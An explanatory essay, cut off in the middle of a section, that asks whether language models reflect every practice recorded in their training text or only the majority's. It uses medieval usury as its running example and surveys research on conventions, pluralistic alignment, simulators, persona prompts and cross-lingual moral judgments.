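# Does a Language Model Trained on All Kinds of Human Writing Reflect Every Practice or Only the Majority's?

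## What the question asks and how a language model learns from text

A large language model is a computer system that has learned to predict how a piece of text will continue by training on a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. The people who wrote the training text lived in many places and over many centuries, and they disagreed about how people should behave, so it is an open question whether a model trained on their writing reflects all of their practices or only the majority's.

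Lending money at interest is a good test case because the written record contains opposing rules about it. Around 1270 the theologian Thomas Aquinas argued in *On Usury* that taking payment for a loan of money is unjust in itself. Money exists to be spent, he reasoned, so a lender who wants both the sum back and a fee for its use is selling something that does not exist. In the same discussion, in his *Summa Theologiae*, he considers as an objection a rule from Deuteronomy that forbids interest on a loan to a "brother" but allows it on a loan to a foreigner. *A Thomistic Approach to Usury*, from the Institute for Human Ecology, explains that medieval writers used "usury" for any charge simply for the favour of lending, above the loan's face value, and not just for an extortionate rate. In 1787 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham took the other side in his *Defence of Usury*, which Liberty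 Fund excerpts. He wrote that an adult of sound mind who knows what he is doing should be free to borrow on whatever terms he thinks fit. In most current writing about loans, people take interest for granted and argue only about the rate.

Suppose a model's training data contains all of these texts, and someone asks the model whether charging interest is wrong. It might answer as a modern bank customer would, or it might lay out the dispute. If told to answer as a confessor in 1270, it might condemn the practice. Each answer reflects some of the texts, and which answer to expect depends on how the model learned.

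### Learning to predict the next word

A language model learns from a body of text called its corpus. Software first splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token the writer used, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make that token more probable. It repeats this across the whole corpus, with no labels to show which writers are correct.

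Some writers in the corpus follow the words "To charge interest on a loan is" with "unjust" and others with "normal", so the model predicts best by spreading its probability over several continuations. These probabilities depend heavily on the preceding text. "Unjust" is likely after a paragraph about scholastic theology but unlikely after one comparing credit cards. A convention that is rare in the corpus as a whole can therefore be the most likely continuation in some contexts. To produce text, the program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favors the most likely tokens.

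Developers call this first and longest stage pretraining. Many add a shorter stage at the end, called mid-training, in which the model keeps predicting tokens, but on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. The result is a base model, which continues documents and has no particular tendency to be helpful. Given the question about interest, it may continue with an answer, more exam questions, or an argument between strangers on a forum.

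Developers turn a base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. They train the model on example answers, and then on ratings, in which people or other models judge which of several answers is better. ChatGPT began this way, as an adaptation of a base model, GPT-3.5. In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) remark that ChatGPT models a kind of dialogue that is much less diverse and much more artificial than everyday conversation. Post-training can change the range of a model's answers as well as their manner, so findings about a base model do not automatically hold for the assistant built on it.

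### What a corpus is a sample of

"All kinds of human writing" is a loose description of any actual corpus. Grieve and colleagues, who are linguists, argue that a language model is a model of a variety of language, meaning a population of texts defined by the social background of the people who produced them (dialect), the social setting in which they were produced (register) and the time (period). English as a whole is a variety, and so are Scottish novels written by women in the twentieth century. A corpus is a sample from such a population. Even a carelessly assembled corpus represents some variety, namely the smallest one that includes all its texts, but it may represent that variety badly. For example, a few emails and transcripts collected in Great Britain represent British English, but not very well.

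Trott, in *What "language" is a language model a model of?*, imagines a corpus of 60 percent Wikipedia articles, 20 percent news stories going back to 1987, and 20 percent social media posts. Changing the proportions, or substituting Victorian prose or transcripts of telephone calls, would produce a model of something else. In Trott's mixture, the medieval doctrine of usury would appear mainly in modern encyclopedia articles and hardly ever in the words of people who lived by it. A model could learn from this corpus that the scholastics condemned interest, but it would find very little evidence of how a merchant of the time excused himself to his priest.

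Grieve and colleagues go further and argue that a society's values show in its patterns of language use, so balancing a corpus across dialects and registers should bring a model closer to the values of the society in general. Their argument is theoretical, and language varieties correspond to practices less closely than it may suggest. Two economists of the same class, country and decade can disagree about moneylending in the same journal, and one historian can describe a dozen conventions that she doesn't follow herself.

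### Practices, conventions and norms

A practice is a way of acting that members of a group share and use to judge one another. Philosophers and psychologists have made finer distinctions within this idea, some of which affect what a model can learn from text.

The standard account of convention is the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out clause by clause. Driving on the right in the United States satisfies it. Everyone keeps right and expects everyone else to. Drivers have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of who drives on which side, since nobody wants a collision. Each prefers that everyone keep right if at least all but one do, and would prefer that everyone keep left if at least all but one kept left. All of this has to be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it,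 knows that the others know it, and so on. The clause about keeping left reflects the fact that conventions are arbitrary, since some other rule would have worked as well.

The ban on usury does not fit this description well. Aquinas would hardly have agreed that the opposite rule would work equally well if everyone followed it, and a lender can profit by breaking the ban even when everyone else keeps it. The ban looks more like what the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls a social norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) summarises her account: people prefer to follow a norm if they believe that others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that others think one ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Brushing one's teeth in the morning is not a norm in this sense, because people would do it whatever they expected of others. Following a convention is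 usually in a person's immediate interest, while following a social norm almost never is. People ordinarily call both "conventions", and this looser usage does little harm when discussing language models, because their training text contains both without labels.

Another objection to Lewis's definition is that it requires too much conformity. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert imagines a circle of friends in which people are supposed to send a thank-you note after a dinner party, though few still do. Under Lewis's definition this is not a convention, which many find odd. Someone could learn the rule from an etiquette book but would see little sign of it in the letters people actually send.

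Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, distinguish the descriptive norm, which is what most people do, from the injunctive norm, which is what most people approve or disapprove of. In their first experiment, they put handbills under the windscreen wipers of cars in a hospital garage and watched whether the 139 returning visitors threw them on the ground. When the experimenters had covered the floor with litter beforehand, 41 percent of visitors littered, compared with 11 percent when the floor had been cleaned. The difference grew to 54 percent against 6 when an accomplice drew attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in plain view. Visitors' behaviour followed the descriptive norm they saw in the garage, even though the injunctive norm against littering was strong and widely held throughout.

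Texts can carry either kind of norm. A sermon against usury and a ledger full of interest payments may come from the same town in the same year, and a model that learns from both has learned that people condemned lending at interest and that people did it. People also sometimes misjudge the norms of their own group. In a study cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent a flat to an unmarried couple, but the same landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. If one of them had written a description of the norm among landlords based on that guess, it would have been wrong.

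### Which majority

"The majority" may mean most people, most texts or most raters, and these majorities can differ. If nine in ten people in a region thought it wrong to charge interest, but the remaining tenth saw nothing wrong with it and wrote nearly all of the newspapers and contracts, most texts from the region would reflect the minority's view. A corpus's majority norm is the convention that appears in it most often, which need not be the norm of most people anywhere.

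The usual method of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model towards answers that human raters score highly. According to Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, this method assumes that a model should fit the "average" human preference and treats differences between raters as noise. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) similarly warns that the method may build a consensus into the model, because developers often pool the ratings. That consensus would be among the raters, who may resemble neither the people who wrote the training text nor the public that uses the model.

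Even "most people" is incomplete until we specify which people. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) show why with a hypothetical example in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Two groups of equal size answer a question with two options. In the first group 80 percent choose option A, and in the second 20 percent do, so half of the whole population chooses it. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still gets the population figure exactly right, but it is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points. A good match with a national average therefore doesn't show, by itself, how well a model represents the minorities within the nation.

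### What it would be to reflect a practice

Someone who says that a model reflects a practice may mean only that the model has learned it, so that its predictions fit the writing of people who follow the practice. For example, given the first half of a scholastic argument against a loan, the model assigns a high probability to the second half. A stronger claim is that one can steer the model, which means getting it to voice the practice through a prompt ("answer as a confessor of 1270") or further training. Or the speaker may mean that the model voices the practice by default, when the prompt names no group, place or period.

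These claims need different evidence, because one can be true of a model while another is false. A model may have learned the case against usury in detail but never bring it up unasked. After post-training, it may give only a softened version of the case, even on request. A fluent answer on request is not conclusive evidence either. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can respond to a group's name with a stereotype instead of what its members actually prefer.

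Researchers also have terms for what a model *should* do where people disagree. Sorensen and colleagues define three kinds of pluralism, and Wu and Bodhwani apply all three to the same invented question, whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

A model has **Overton pluralism** if it presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window" in political science, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. On car-free streets, the model would present the case for expanding them broadly, for expanding them with exemptions, and for leaving access as it is. It is hard to decide how wide the window should be. If it is too wide, it gives fringe positions a false balance with well-supported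 ones. Its edges also depend on who is asked. A flat ban on interest, for example, would probably get more support in a poll of observant Muslims than in a poll of London bankers.

**Steerable pluralism** is a model's ability to adopt a requested view and answer faithfully from it. If asked to put access for people with limited mobility first, the model would work out what that priority implies for the streets and stick to it. Somebody has to decide which views people may request, and the model may caricature a view that is specified too broadly.

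**Distributional pluralism** requires the model to give each answer as often as a chosen population gives it. Wu and Bodhwani write this as P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), where, for question x and reference group g, P_M is the model's probability of giving answer y and P_H is the share of people in g who give it. If residents split 50, 30 and 20 percent over the three options for the streets, so should the model's answers over many runs. The model would then also give harmful opinions as often as the population does, and it is unclear which population a general-purpose chatbot should match. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), base models come somewhat close to this kind of pluralism, but with respect to the opinions in their pretraining data, where someone who wrote a lot counts for more than someone who wrote nothing.

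A model can cover the full range of views without matching how common each one is. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, had several models write book reviews, then grouped the sentences from these and from human reviews on Goodreads by the point they made. Some models under some prompts covered nearly every group, but the rarer points were still underrepresented. The models were mostly small ones from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the gap may be different in current systems. A model can also match the proportions without showing each user the full range. If one person in two hundred condemns all interest, a model with perfect distributional pluralism will condemn it in about one of every two hundred replies, and a user who asks only once will almost certainly not see that answer.

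People who disagree about what models reflect hold roughly three views. Some think a model learns every practice recorded in its corpus, and that a suitable prompt can bring out any of them. Others think a model's output reflects the majority of its data, whatever else the model may have stored. A third group thinks that writing, and therefore the corpus, was never a fair sample of what people do.

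## The view that the model holds every practice and can be asked for any of them

People who hold this view argue that to predict Aquinas, Bentham and the small print of a credit card agreement, a model has to learn how each continues, so a user who supplies the right opening should be able to get any of the three. They would grant that a chatbot asked about interest with no further context will sound like a modern bank customer. But they hold that the question of what the model thinks about usury has no answer until someone specifies the context.

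### Simulators and role-play

The writer known as janus gave the idea an influential form in *Simulators* (2022), an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. It compares a text predictor to a law of physics, which governs both a falling rock and a scheming politician but does not share the politician's aims. The essay distinguishes the simulator, the learned rule for continuing text, from the simulacra, the characters and events that appear when the rule runs on a particular prompt. On this view, Aquinas's low opinion of moneylenders would belong to a simulacrum, not to the simulator.

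To explain why a simulator can produce so many characters, janus argues from the training objective that a model whose prediction error on unseen text kept falling would have to be learning every pattern that language records. A prompt could then bring out a version of anyone the training text describes, and even of people it could have described but doesn't. A related claim, which janus calls the prediction orthogonality thesis, is that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of competence up to the limit of the model's own power. This follows if an agent of any intelligence could have any goal, and if agents are predictable in principle. Applied to practices, the thesis means that the prediction task doesn't favour the lender over the friar who condemns him, since both are sources of text to predict.

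This argument is about what a predictor could do in the limit. *Simulators* concedes that real training may never bring the error down that far, and a practice with a handful of surviving texts may be among the last things a model learns.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, use the same vocabulary more cautiously and illustrate it with the game of twenty questions. A player asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. The chatbot never settled on an object at the start, and each answer only shrank the set of candidates. They argue that roles work the same way. At any point in a conversation, the model's probabilities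 cover a range of characters consistent with the text so far, and each new line narrows the range.

The model's roles come from the novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews in its training text. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a base model has no "true authentic voice" underneath them, and explicitly take no position on whether the characters are represented anywhere inside the model. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) claims that all possible simulacra already exist in the model, which can't display them all without prompting. That is a much stronger claim, and the game of twenty questions doesn't support it. The game shows that a model can produce a consistent answer on the spot, which is some reason to doubt that the answer was there beforehand.

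### A superposition of perspectives

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, widen the idea from characters to perspectives. They use "perspective" to mean any context from which a model has to simulate behaviour, including that of a community or of a computer log file that no person wrote. They compare a model to a particle in quantum mechanics, which is in several states at once until someone measures it. A model is similarly in many perspectives at once, and a prompt brings out one of them. They attribute this to the corpus, whose texts come from people with different values and backgrounds, and argue that any use of a model induces some perspective.

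Their main experiment tested how easily the perspective changes. They gave a March 2023 version of ChatGPT two standard psychological questionnaires, one on personal values such as tradition and achievement, the other on cultural values such as individualism. Before each question they placed text unrelated to values, such as a short conversation about chess or grammar, or the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on jazz. In another variant they wrote the question as computer code. They ran every questionnaire with 50 random orderings of the answer options, so that a tendency to pick the first option couldn't explain the results.

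The topic of conversation and the text format each shifted the scores on every value in both questionnaires. The music articles shifted nine of the ten personal values and four of the six cultural ones. A conversation about jokes produced higher scores for indulgence than one about grammar, and questions written as C++ code produced lower scores for benevolence than questions in a chat. The shifts caused by this irrelevant material were often larger than those psychologists have recorded in people over eight years of early adulthood.

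This is good evidence against treating a model as an individual with settled values, but weaker evidence that the model contains the perspectives of actual communities. Jazz and gospel listeners may well have different values, but nobody checked whether the model's answers moved towards those of either group, and no community expresses its values in C++ code. Kovač and colleagues themselves ask whether all the cultural perspectives that models express come from the training data, or whether models "hallucinate" some of them.

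### The model as a microcosm of society

*LLMs grasp morality in concept* (Pock, Ye and Moore, 2023) makes the most ambitious philosophical case for this view. It begins with how a person comes to understand a word like "fairness". A child hears the word in connection with effort, reward, rules and complaints, and the concept is the whole network of these connections. Other people have somewhat different networks. The paper calls all of a society's networks together the "social totality", and treats it as if it were a single mind that constantly contradicts itself.

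On this view, values exist mainly in language, so all text taken together is, if not identical to society as a whole, at least a very good model of it. A large language model approximates all that text, so before post-training it is a microcosm of the society that wrote it, including its history and disagreements. The model doesn't need a physical body for this, and might be worse off with one, since any particular body would tie it to one person's experience.

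Pock and colleagues argue that post-training removes moral systems the model already has and leaves behind the values of the people who carry it out. Developers usually describe it as giving human values to a system that has none. To make a model pluralist, Pock and colleagues prefer to preserve the whole history of disagreement that gave each value its meaning, rather than choose a set of approved values and build each of them in. For usury, their approach would keep the connections that run from Deuteronomy through the scholastics to complaints about payday loans, whereas building in approved values would give the model a few acceptable positions on interest.

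The paper acknowledges that a model can capture only the part of the social totality that people have put into text, so a culture with a strong oral tradition gets lost among the others. The size of that gap is a question for the view that writing was never a fair sample. Also, even if a model absorbed all of a society's contradictions, a user might not be able to get one side of a dispute from it without elements of the other side mixed in.

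### Moral concepts inside the model

These accounts all infer what is in the model from its output. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the internals of seven base models and the post-trained version of each. It uses moral foundations theory, a psychological framework that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

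As a model processes a text, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers fed each model about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, along with scenarios that merely broke a social convention. For a given layer and foundation they averaged the activations over that foundation's scenarios and subtracted the average over a set of contrasting ones:

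v = mean(activations for the foundation) − mean(activations for the contrast)

The result is a direction in the space of activations. If it stands for loyalty, for example, then other texts about loyalty should lie further along it than texts that aren't about loyalty. To check this, the team took Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled by foundation, gave the models the posts without the labels, and measured how far along the direction each one lay.

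Their measure of separation is the standardised Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the scores of one group of posts would have to move to match the comparison group's distribution, divided by the pooled standard deviation. A value of 0 means no difference, and 0.5 means an average shift of half a standard deviation. In the seven base models, all 35 combinations of model and foundation showed a significant separation, with distances from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority was the most distinct foundation and loyalty the least.

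Post-training changed this structure but did not create it. It sharpened care in one Llama model and sanctity in Mistral, but blurred all five foundations in the smallest Qwen model. The directions also affect what models say. In 68 of 70 cases, adding a foundation's direction to a model's activations while it answered a moral questionnaire raised its score for that foundation roughly in proportion to the amount added, and subtracting the direction lowered the score.

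So a text predictor does learn to tell kinds of moral concern apart before anyone rates its answers, as we would expect on the microcosm account. But the separations are modest. At a distance of 0.16, two groups of scores overlap almost completely, and the team reported each distance at the layer where it was largest. The five foundations are also far broader than any practice. A friar who calls all interest unjust and a banker who calls default unjust are both talking about fairness, and a model could place both on the fairness axis even if it could predict very little about how either would judge a particular loan.

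### Asking in another language

Two recent studies found that the language of a question changes a model's moral judgments, but doesn't reliably move them towards those of the people who speak it. The studies tested versions of the idea that if Russian texts record Russian practices, asking in Russian should elicit them.

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) put moral dilemmas to 13 models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The most useful of their four collections contains dilemmas that people had judged in their own language, so translation can't distort the comparison. The researchers scored how well the models' judgments matched the majority judgment in each language, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The scores were 0.75 for English, 0.63 for Spanish, 0.62 for Chinese, 0.57 for Russian, 0.47 for Arabic and 0.32 for Hindi. On a separate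 collection with Chinese judgments, the models agreed with the Chinese annotators slightly better when asked in Russian than when asked in Chinese.

The explanations varied less than the verdicts. In Qwen-3.5-27B, the model the team studied most closely, the explanations appealed most often to consequences in five of the six languages and to duty in Hindi. The models' choices also did not track the moral values of the people who had judged the dilemmas. Those people's concern for care did not significantly predict the models' choices in any of the six languages.

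To see where the reasoning might come from, Farid and colleagues searched the open training data of a model called OLMo-2 for phrases that matched its answers. Only about 3 percent of the words in its English answers overlapped word for word with the training text they retrieved, and the share was similarly low in the other languages, so the model was not simply copying its training text. The matching documents were mostly in the language of the answer (about 97 percent for English, 89 percent for Chinese and 85 percent for Spanish). For Chinese, Hindi and Russian answers, most also came from the corresponding part of the world. But for both Arabic and Hindi, the ten web addresses that turned up most often were mostly English pages.

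Local text was therefore in the corpus, and the model's wording drew on something like it. This fits the claim that a model learns from many communities, but it counts against the idea that their language alone will bring out their moral outlook. The tracing is limited because a shared phrase doesn't show that a document caused an answer, OLMo-2 is mainly an English model, and the close analysis of reasoning was done on a different model.

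Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compared gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model of the GPT-4 generation, with national populations. They used 13 questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study on whether acts such as cheating on taxes, divorce or euthanasia can be justified, answered on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They asked the model each question ten times in each language the surveys had used and averaged the answers.

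The model's answers differed between languages, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also differed less between Western and non-Western countries than the survey responses do. On taking bribes or dodging fares, the answers in every language were almost absolute condemnations, much stricter than those of real respondents. On abortion, divorce and homosexuality, the answers clustered around those typical of Western countries and were further from public opinion elsewhere. The paper is inconsistent about whether they were stricter or more lenient than opinion in those other countries. On political violence, however, the model's answers varied more between countries than people's do.

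Part of the mismatch arises because Vicario and colleagues collected one set of answers per language, so Argentina, Chile and Mexico all received the same Spanish answers, however much their populations disagree. People with different practices also write in the same language. The corpus contains the Spanish of both a Jesuit economist and a pawnbroker in Lima, and other influences, such as state media, also shape what gets written. A defender of the view can fairly say that neither study asked the models to speak for anyone in particular. Low agreement in Hindi may also reflect poor command of Hindi more than ignorance of Indian morals, especially since Qwen's explanations were shorter in Hindi.

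Both studies also treated the majority or average of a population as the correct answer, so a model that accurately voiced a minority practice would have scored lower for it.

### Asking for a persona

A more direct method is to tell the model who to be. Kovač and colleagues tested this in 16 models, the newest from 2023. Their prompts described a person who cares strongly about a value such as power or individualism, and the model then answered the questionnaire as that person. The researchers rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1 and defined controllability as the average score on the targeted values minus the average score on the rest. Controllability would be about 0 for a model that ignored the persona and 1 for a model that gave the targeted values the maximum score and all others the minimum.

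The table shows the best result for each of four models across the prompt wordings tried in the full runs. The first three models had been through post-training.

| Model | Personal values | Cultural values | Personality traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| LLaMa 66B, tuned by the company Upstage | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
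| LLaMa 65B, base model | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Persona prompts clearly work to some extent, but least well on cultural values, which are the closest of the three to shared practices. No wording was best for every model and questionnaire.

The untuned model, in the last row, hardly responded to the personas, which seems to count against the view that it is the richest source of perspectives. But a base model hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so a one-line description followed by a multiple-choice question may simply be a poor way to prompt it. A longer document in the right style might work better. If so, post-training makes a model's perspectives easier to call up by name, even if it also narrows the range of its default answers. We can't tell from a base model's low controllability whether the perspectives are missing or just hard to reach.

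The test is also easy in one important respect, because the prompt states the value that the questionnaire then measures. A model told that someone cares enormously about power can answer questions about power from that description alone, without knowing how any real group lives. Speaking for a real group is harder, and the most detailed empirical criticism of the view concerns that task.

### An outsider's picture of the group

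*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) argues that a model asked to speak as a member of a group tends to give an outsider's picture of it. People writing on the web rarely state their identity. The phrase "a blind person" often comes from a sighted writer discussing blind people, so it steers the model towards what others say about the group. One model, asked for the views of a person with impaired vision on immigration, began by saying that it might not be able to observe the border visually, which few blind people would think worth mentioning.

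To test the argument, they recruited 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities of race, gender, age and disability. Some answered questions as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers put the same questions to four models from 2023, including GPT-4, with prompts that assigned an identity, and collected 100 answers for each combination. They used six measures of similarity to test whether the models' answers were closer to those of real group members or to the outsiders' imitations.

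Wang and colleagues asked four models what it is like to have a given identity in American society and compared the answers on six measures, which gave 24 comparisons for each group. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' version than to the group's own in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The researchers suggest that others mention these identities more often than the people who have them do, since White Americans rarely remark on being White, while people who are neither blind nor non-binary write a great deal about those who are. Many other groups showed no such consistent pattern. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive, because the assigned identity hardly changed the answers.

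Their other main charge is flattening: a model's answers for a group vary less than those of its members. A hundred women asked about their lives would give replies that differ with age, race, income and temperament, while a model asked a hundred times tends to repeat itself. Wang and colleagues blame the training objective, which they say rewards a model for the likeliest text and so discourages a wide range of answers. This explanation is incomplete, because the objective also rewards getting the spread of continuations right. All four models had also been tuned for conversation or instructions, and the experiment can't separate the effects of tuning and pretraining. The flattening they measured doesn't depend on this explanation, however.

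The remedies tested in the same study give this view some support. Replacing the label "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to those of real group members, presumably because people's names appear beside their own writing, while labels appear beside what others write about them. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied. If a better prompt gets a better answer, then the model did learn from the insiders' writing, and the label was just a poor way of asking for it.

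This reply is correct but incomplete. Both remedies reduced the problem without removing it. Using first names is hardest for blind and non-binary people, two of the groups the models misrepresented most often, because no first name indicates that someone is blind or reliably indicates that someone is non-binary. The best way to get an insider's voice out of a text predictor is to begin a document that an insider might have written, but people who can do that already know a lot about the group. Someone who wants to learn about an unfamiliar practice will usually ask about it by its label, and cannot tell an insider's answer from a fluent imitation.

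### A record of a practice and a share in it

A further objection applies even if the model's picture of every group is accurate. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to write out the even numbers but, after 1000, writes 1004, 1008 and 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. The examples he learned from were all below 1000, and they fit his rule as well as ours. Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. On a common reading of the passage, 1002 is correct because a community of people go on that way and correct those who don't. On this reading, following a rule is something people do together, and a record of what they did in the past can't by itself determine what they should do next.

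The record on usury is finite in this way. Suppose someone asks a model, speaking as a confessor of 1270, whether a payment app may reward customers for leaving money in their accounts. The scholastic texts don't mention payment apps. A real confessor would have given a ruling, other clerics might have overruled him, and the outcome of that dispute would have been part of the practice. The model can produce a ruling, but nobody who lives by the practice is there to accept or reject it. Shanahan and colleagues make the related point that people learn language by growing up among other speakers who share their world, whereas a language model learns from a body of text.

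Not all philosophers who apply Wittgenstein to AI are pessimistic. Perez Escobar and Sarikaya (2024), in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, treat his remarks on rule-following as practical guidance. They argue that developers can use whatever leads people to agree on how to apply a rule as a guide to what to control when assembling training data and writing explicit restrictions for models. They also argue that techniques that already work are consistent with this view. On their account, better training can reduce the problem of rule-following.

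One reply to the objection is that training does involve correction, since the model's predictions are corrected against what people wrote, and some of those people were following the practice in question. But they wrote before the model was trained, so they aren't responding to anything new it produces. Raters do respond to new answers in post-training, but they seldom belong to the group whose practice is at issue. Pock and colleagues, who argue that meaning shows itself in taking part in the language-game and that models can do this, concede a version of the point. They acknowledge that a model learns at one time and produces language at another, while people do both together.

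A more modest reply is that a model can reflect a practice well enough for most purposes without taking part in it. It would be enough for the model to say what a practitioner would say, as a historian can say what a confessor would have told a moneylender without being a priest. This seems right for questions close to those the texts discuss. For new questions, the philosophical objection becomes the empirical question of whether people who live by the practice would accept the model's answer as one of their own. Researchers can ask observant Muslims this about interest, or blind people about immigration, but they can't ask the confessors of 1270, so a modern model's rulings in their name can be checked only against the surviving texts.

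## The view that the model speaks for the majority of its data

Most people who ask a chatbot whether it is wrong to charge interest don't name a century or a creed. The view that a model speaks for the majority of its data is a claim about the answer these people get. Whatever else the model could say on request, supporters of this view think a user who simply asks will hear the norms of whoever wrote most of the corpus. Their argument runs as follows:

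1. Some groups wrote far more of the corpus than others.
2. Training fits the model's probabilities to how often each pattern appears in the corpus.
3. When the model produces text, it favours the most frequent pattern.
4. So when a prompt names no group, place or period, the answer carries the norms of the groups that wrote the most.

The third premise is needed because the first two alone would produce a model whose answers vary in the same proportions as the corpus. A minority convention falls below its share of the corpus only if something else favours the larger group, such as a low temperature. Kerche, Zook and Graham, in *The silicon gaze*, call this tendency to follow the most common patterns in the data "pattern bias". They write that if one place appears beside the words "beautiful skyline" ten times as often as another, the model will rank it higher for beauty.

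Two papers from 2021 made early versions of the argument. Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that text gathered from the web over-represents dominant viewpoints, however much developers collect. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues applied the point to norms in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a catalogue of 21 risks written mainly at the AI company DeepMind. They argued that a model that treats a "family" as always consisting of a father, a mother and a child burdens people whose families are different. They traced such risks largely to training data that over-represents some social identities.

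### Early evidence from GPT-3

In 2021 researchers from several countries asked GPT-3, which OpenAI had launched the year before, to summarise texts that took a clear moral position. Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) reported in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* that the position sometimes changed in the summary. GPT-3 was then close to a plain base model, so later stages of training are unlikely to explain the result. More than 93 percent of its training data was in English, compared with 1.8 percent in French, the next most common language, and 0.8 percent in Spanish.

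One of the texts was the opening of a 1996 Australian firearms law, which defines gun ownership as a privilege that depends on public safety. GPT-3's summary described the law as a first step towards confiscating all firearms and ending the right to self-defence, and included a call for Australians to contact their representatives. Johnson and colleagues found at least one altered summary in almost every batch of three to five. They compared the changes with the World Values Survey and concluded that many moved the text towards opinions common in the United States.

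Johnson later went back to the raw outputs, and the counts in the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) are more mixed.

| Text that GPT-3 summarised | Summaries | Kept the text's values |
|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms law | 6 | 4 |
| Passage from Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* | 9 | 3 |
| Angela Merkel's 2015 speech on refugees | 20 | 5 |
| French government text on secularism | 12 | 1 |
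| UN convention on discrimination against women | 8 | 7 |

The model reversed the firearms law in one of six attempts. It did worse with de Beauvoir, who was mocking the man who wants a woman to resist him cleverly before giving in. One summary turned this into advice that women are attracted to dangerous men. Of the fifteen failed attempts at Merkel's speech, ten changed the speech's values and five made little sense.

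The last row contradicts the 2022 paper, which reported that GPT-3's summaries of the UN convention leaned against abortion. The corrected count is evidence against the idea that GPT-3 has an American accent. In the World Values Survey, 62 percent of US respondents placed abortion in the less justifiable half of the scale, so a simple pull towards American opinion should have made the summaries lean against abortion. Johnson suggests that texts negotiated among many nations may keep their values better when summarized. The convention's plain legal sentences may also just have been easier to paraphrase than de Beauvoir's irony.

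Some of the other changes can also be explained without American influence. Several summaries of Merkel's speech called for limits on immigration, but so did many Germans in 2015. GPT-3 also failed to preserve the message of a 1964 speech by Malcolm X, an American, either because his was a minority view or because the model summarised badly. The researchers chose texts that they expected to cause trouble, and Johnson presents the examples as illustrations, not as estimates of how often values change. OpenAI kept updating GPT-3 while they worked, and nobody can repeat the test because the version they used no longer exists.

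*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023, most of them at the AI company Anthropic) compared a model's answers to questions from international opinion surveys with the answers people gave in each country. By default, the model's answers were most like those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking it to answer from a particular country's point of view moved its answers towards that country's opinions, though sometimes by using stereotypes. Translating the questions did not reliably have this effect. Vicario and colleagues found a similar Western lean in a later OpenAI model.

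### Where people agree and where they don't

If a model favours the most frequent answer, it should match people well when nearly all of them agree and badly when they are divided. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested this with dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and commenters judge whether it was wrong. The posts came from the second half of 2024, too recent to be in the training data of the GPT models tested. To make it harder for any model to rely on memorised forum content, the researchers had a model rewrite each post and kept only those it no longer identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, or about 32 each.

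For each dilemma, the researchers asked each of ten models for a verdict and a reason as many times as there were human judgments. They then measured the gap between the two sets of verdicts:

Δ = |P_human(acceptable) − P_model(acceptable)|

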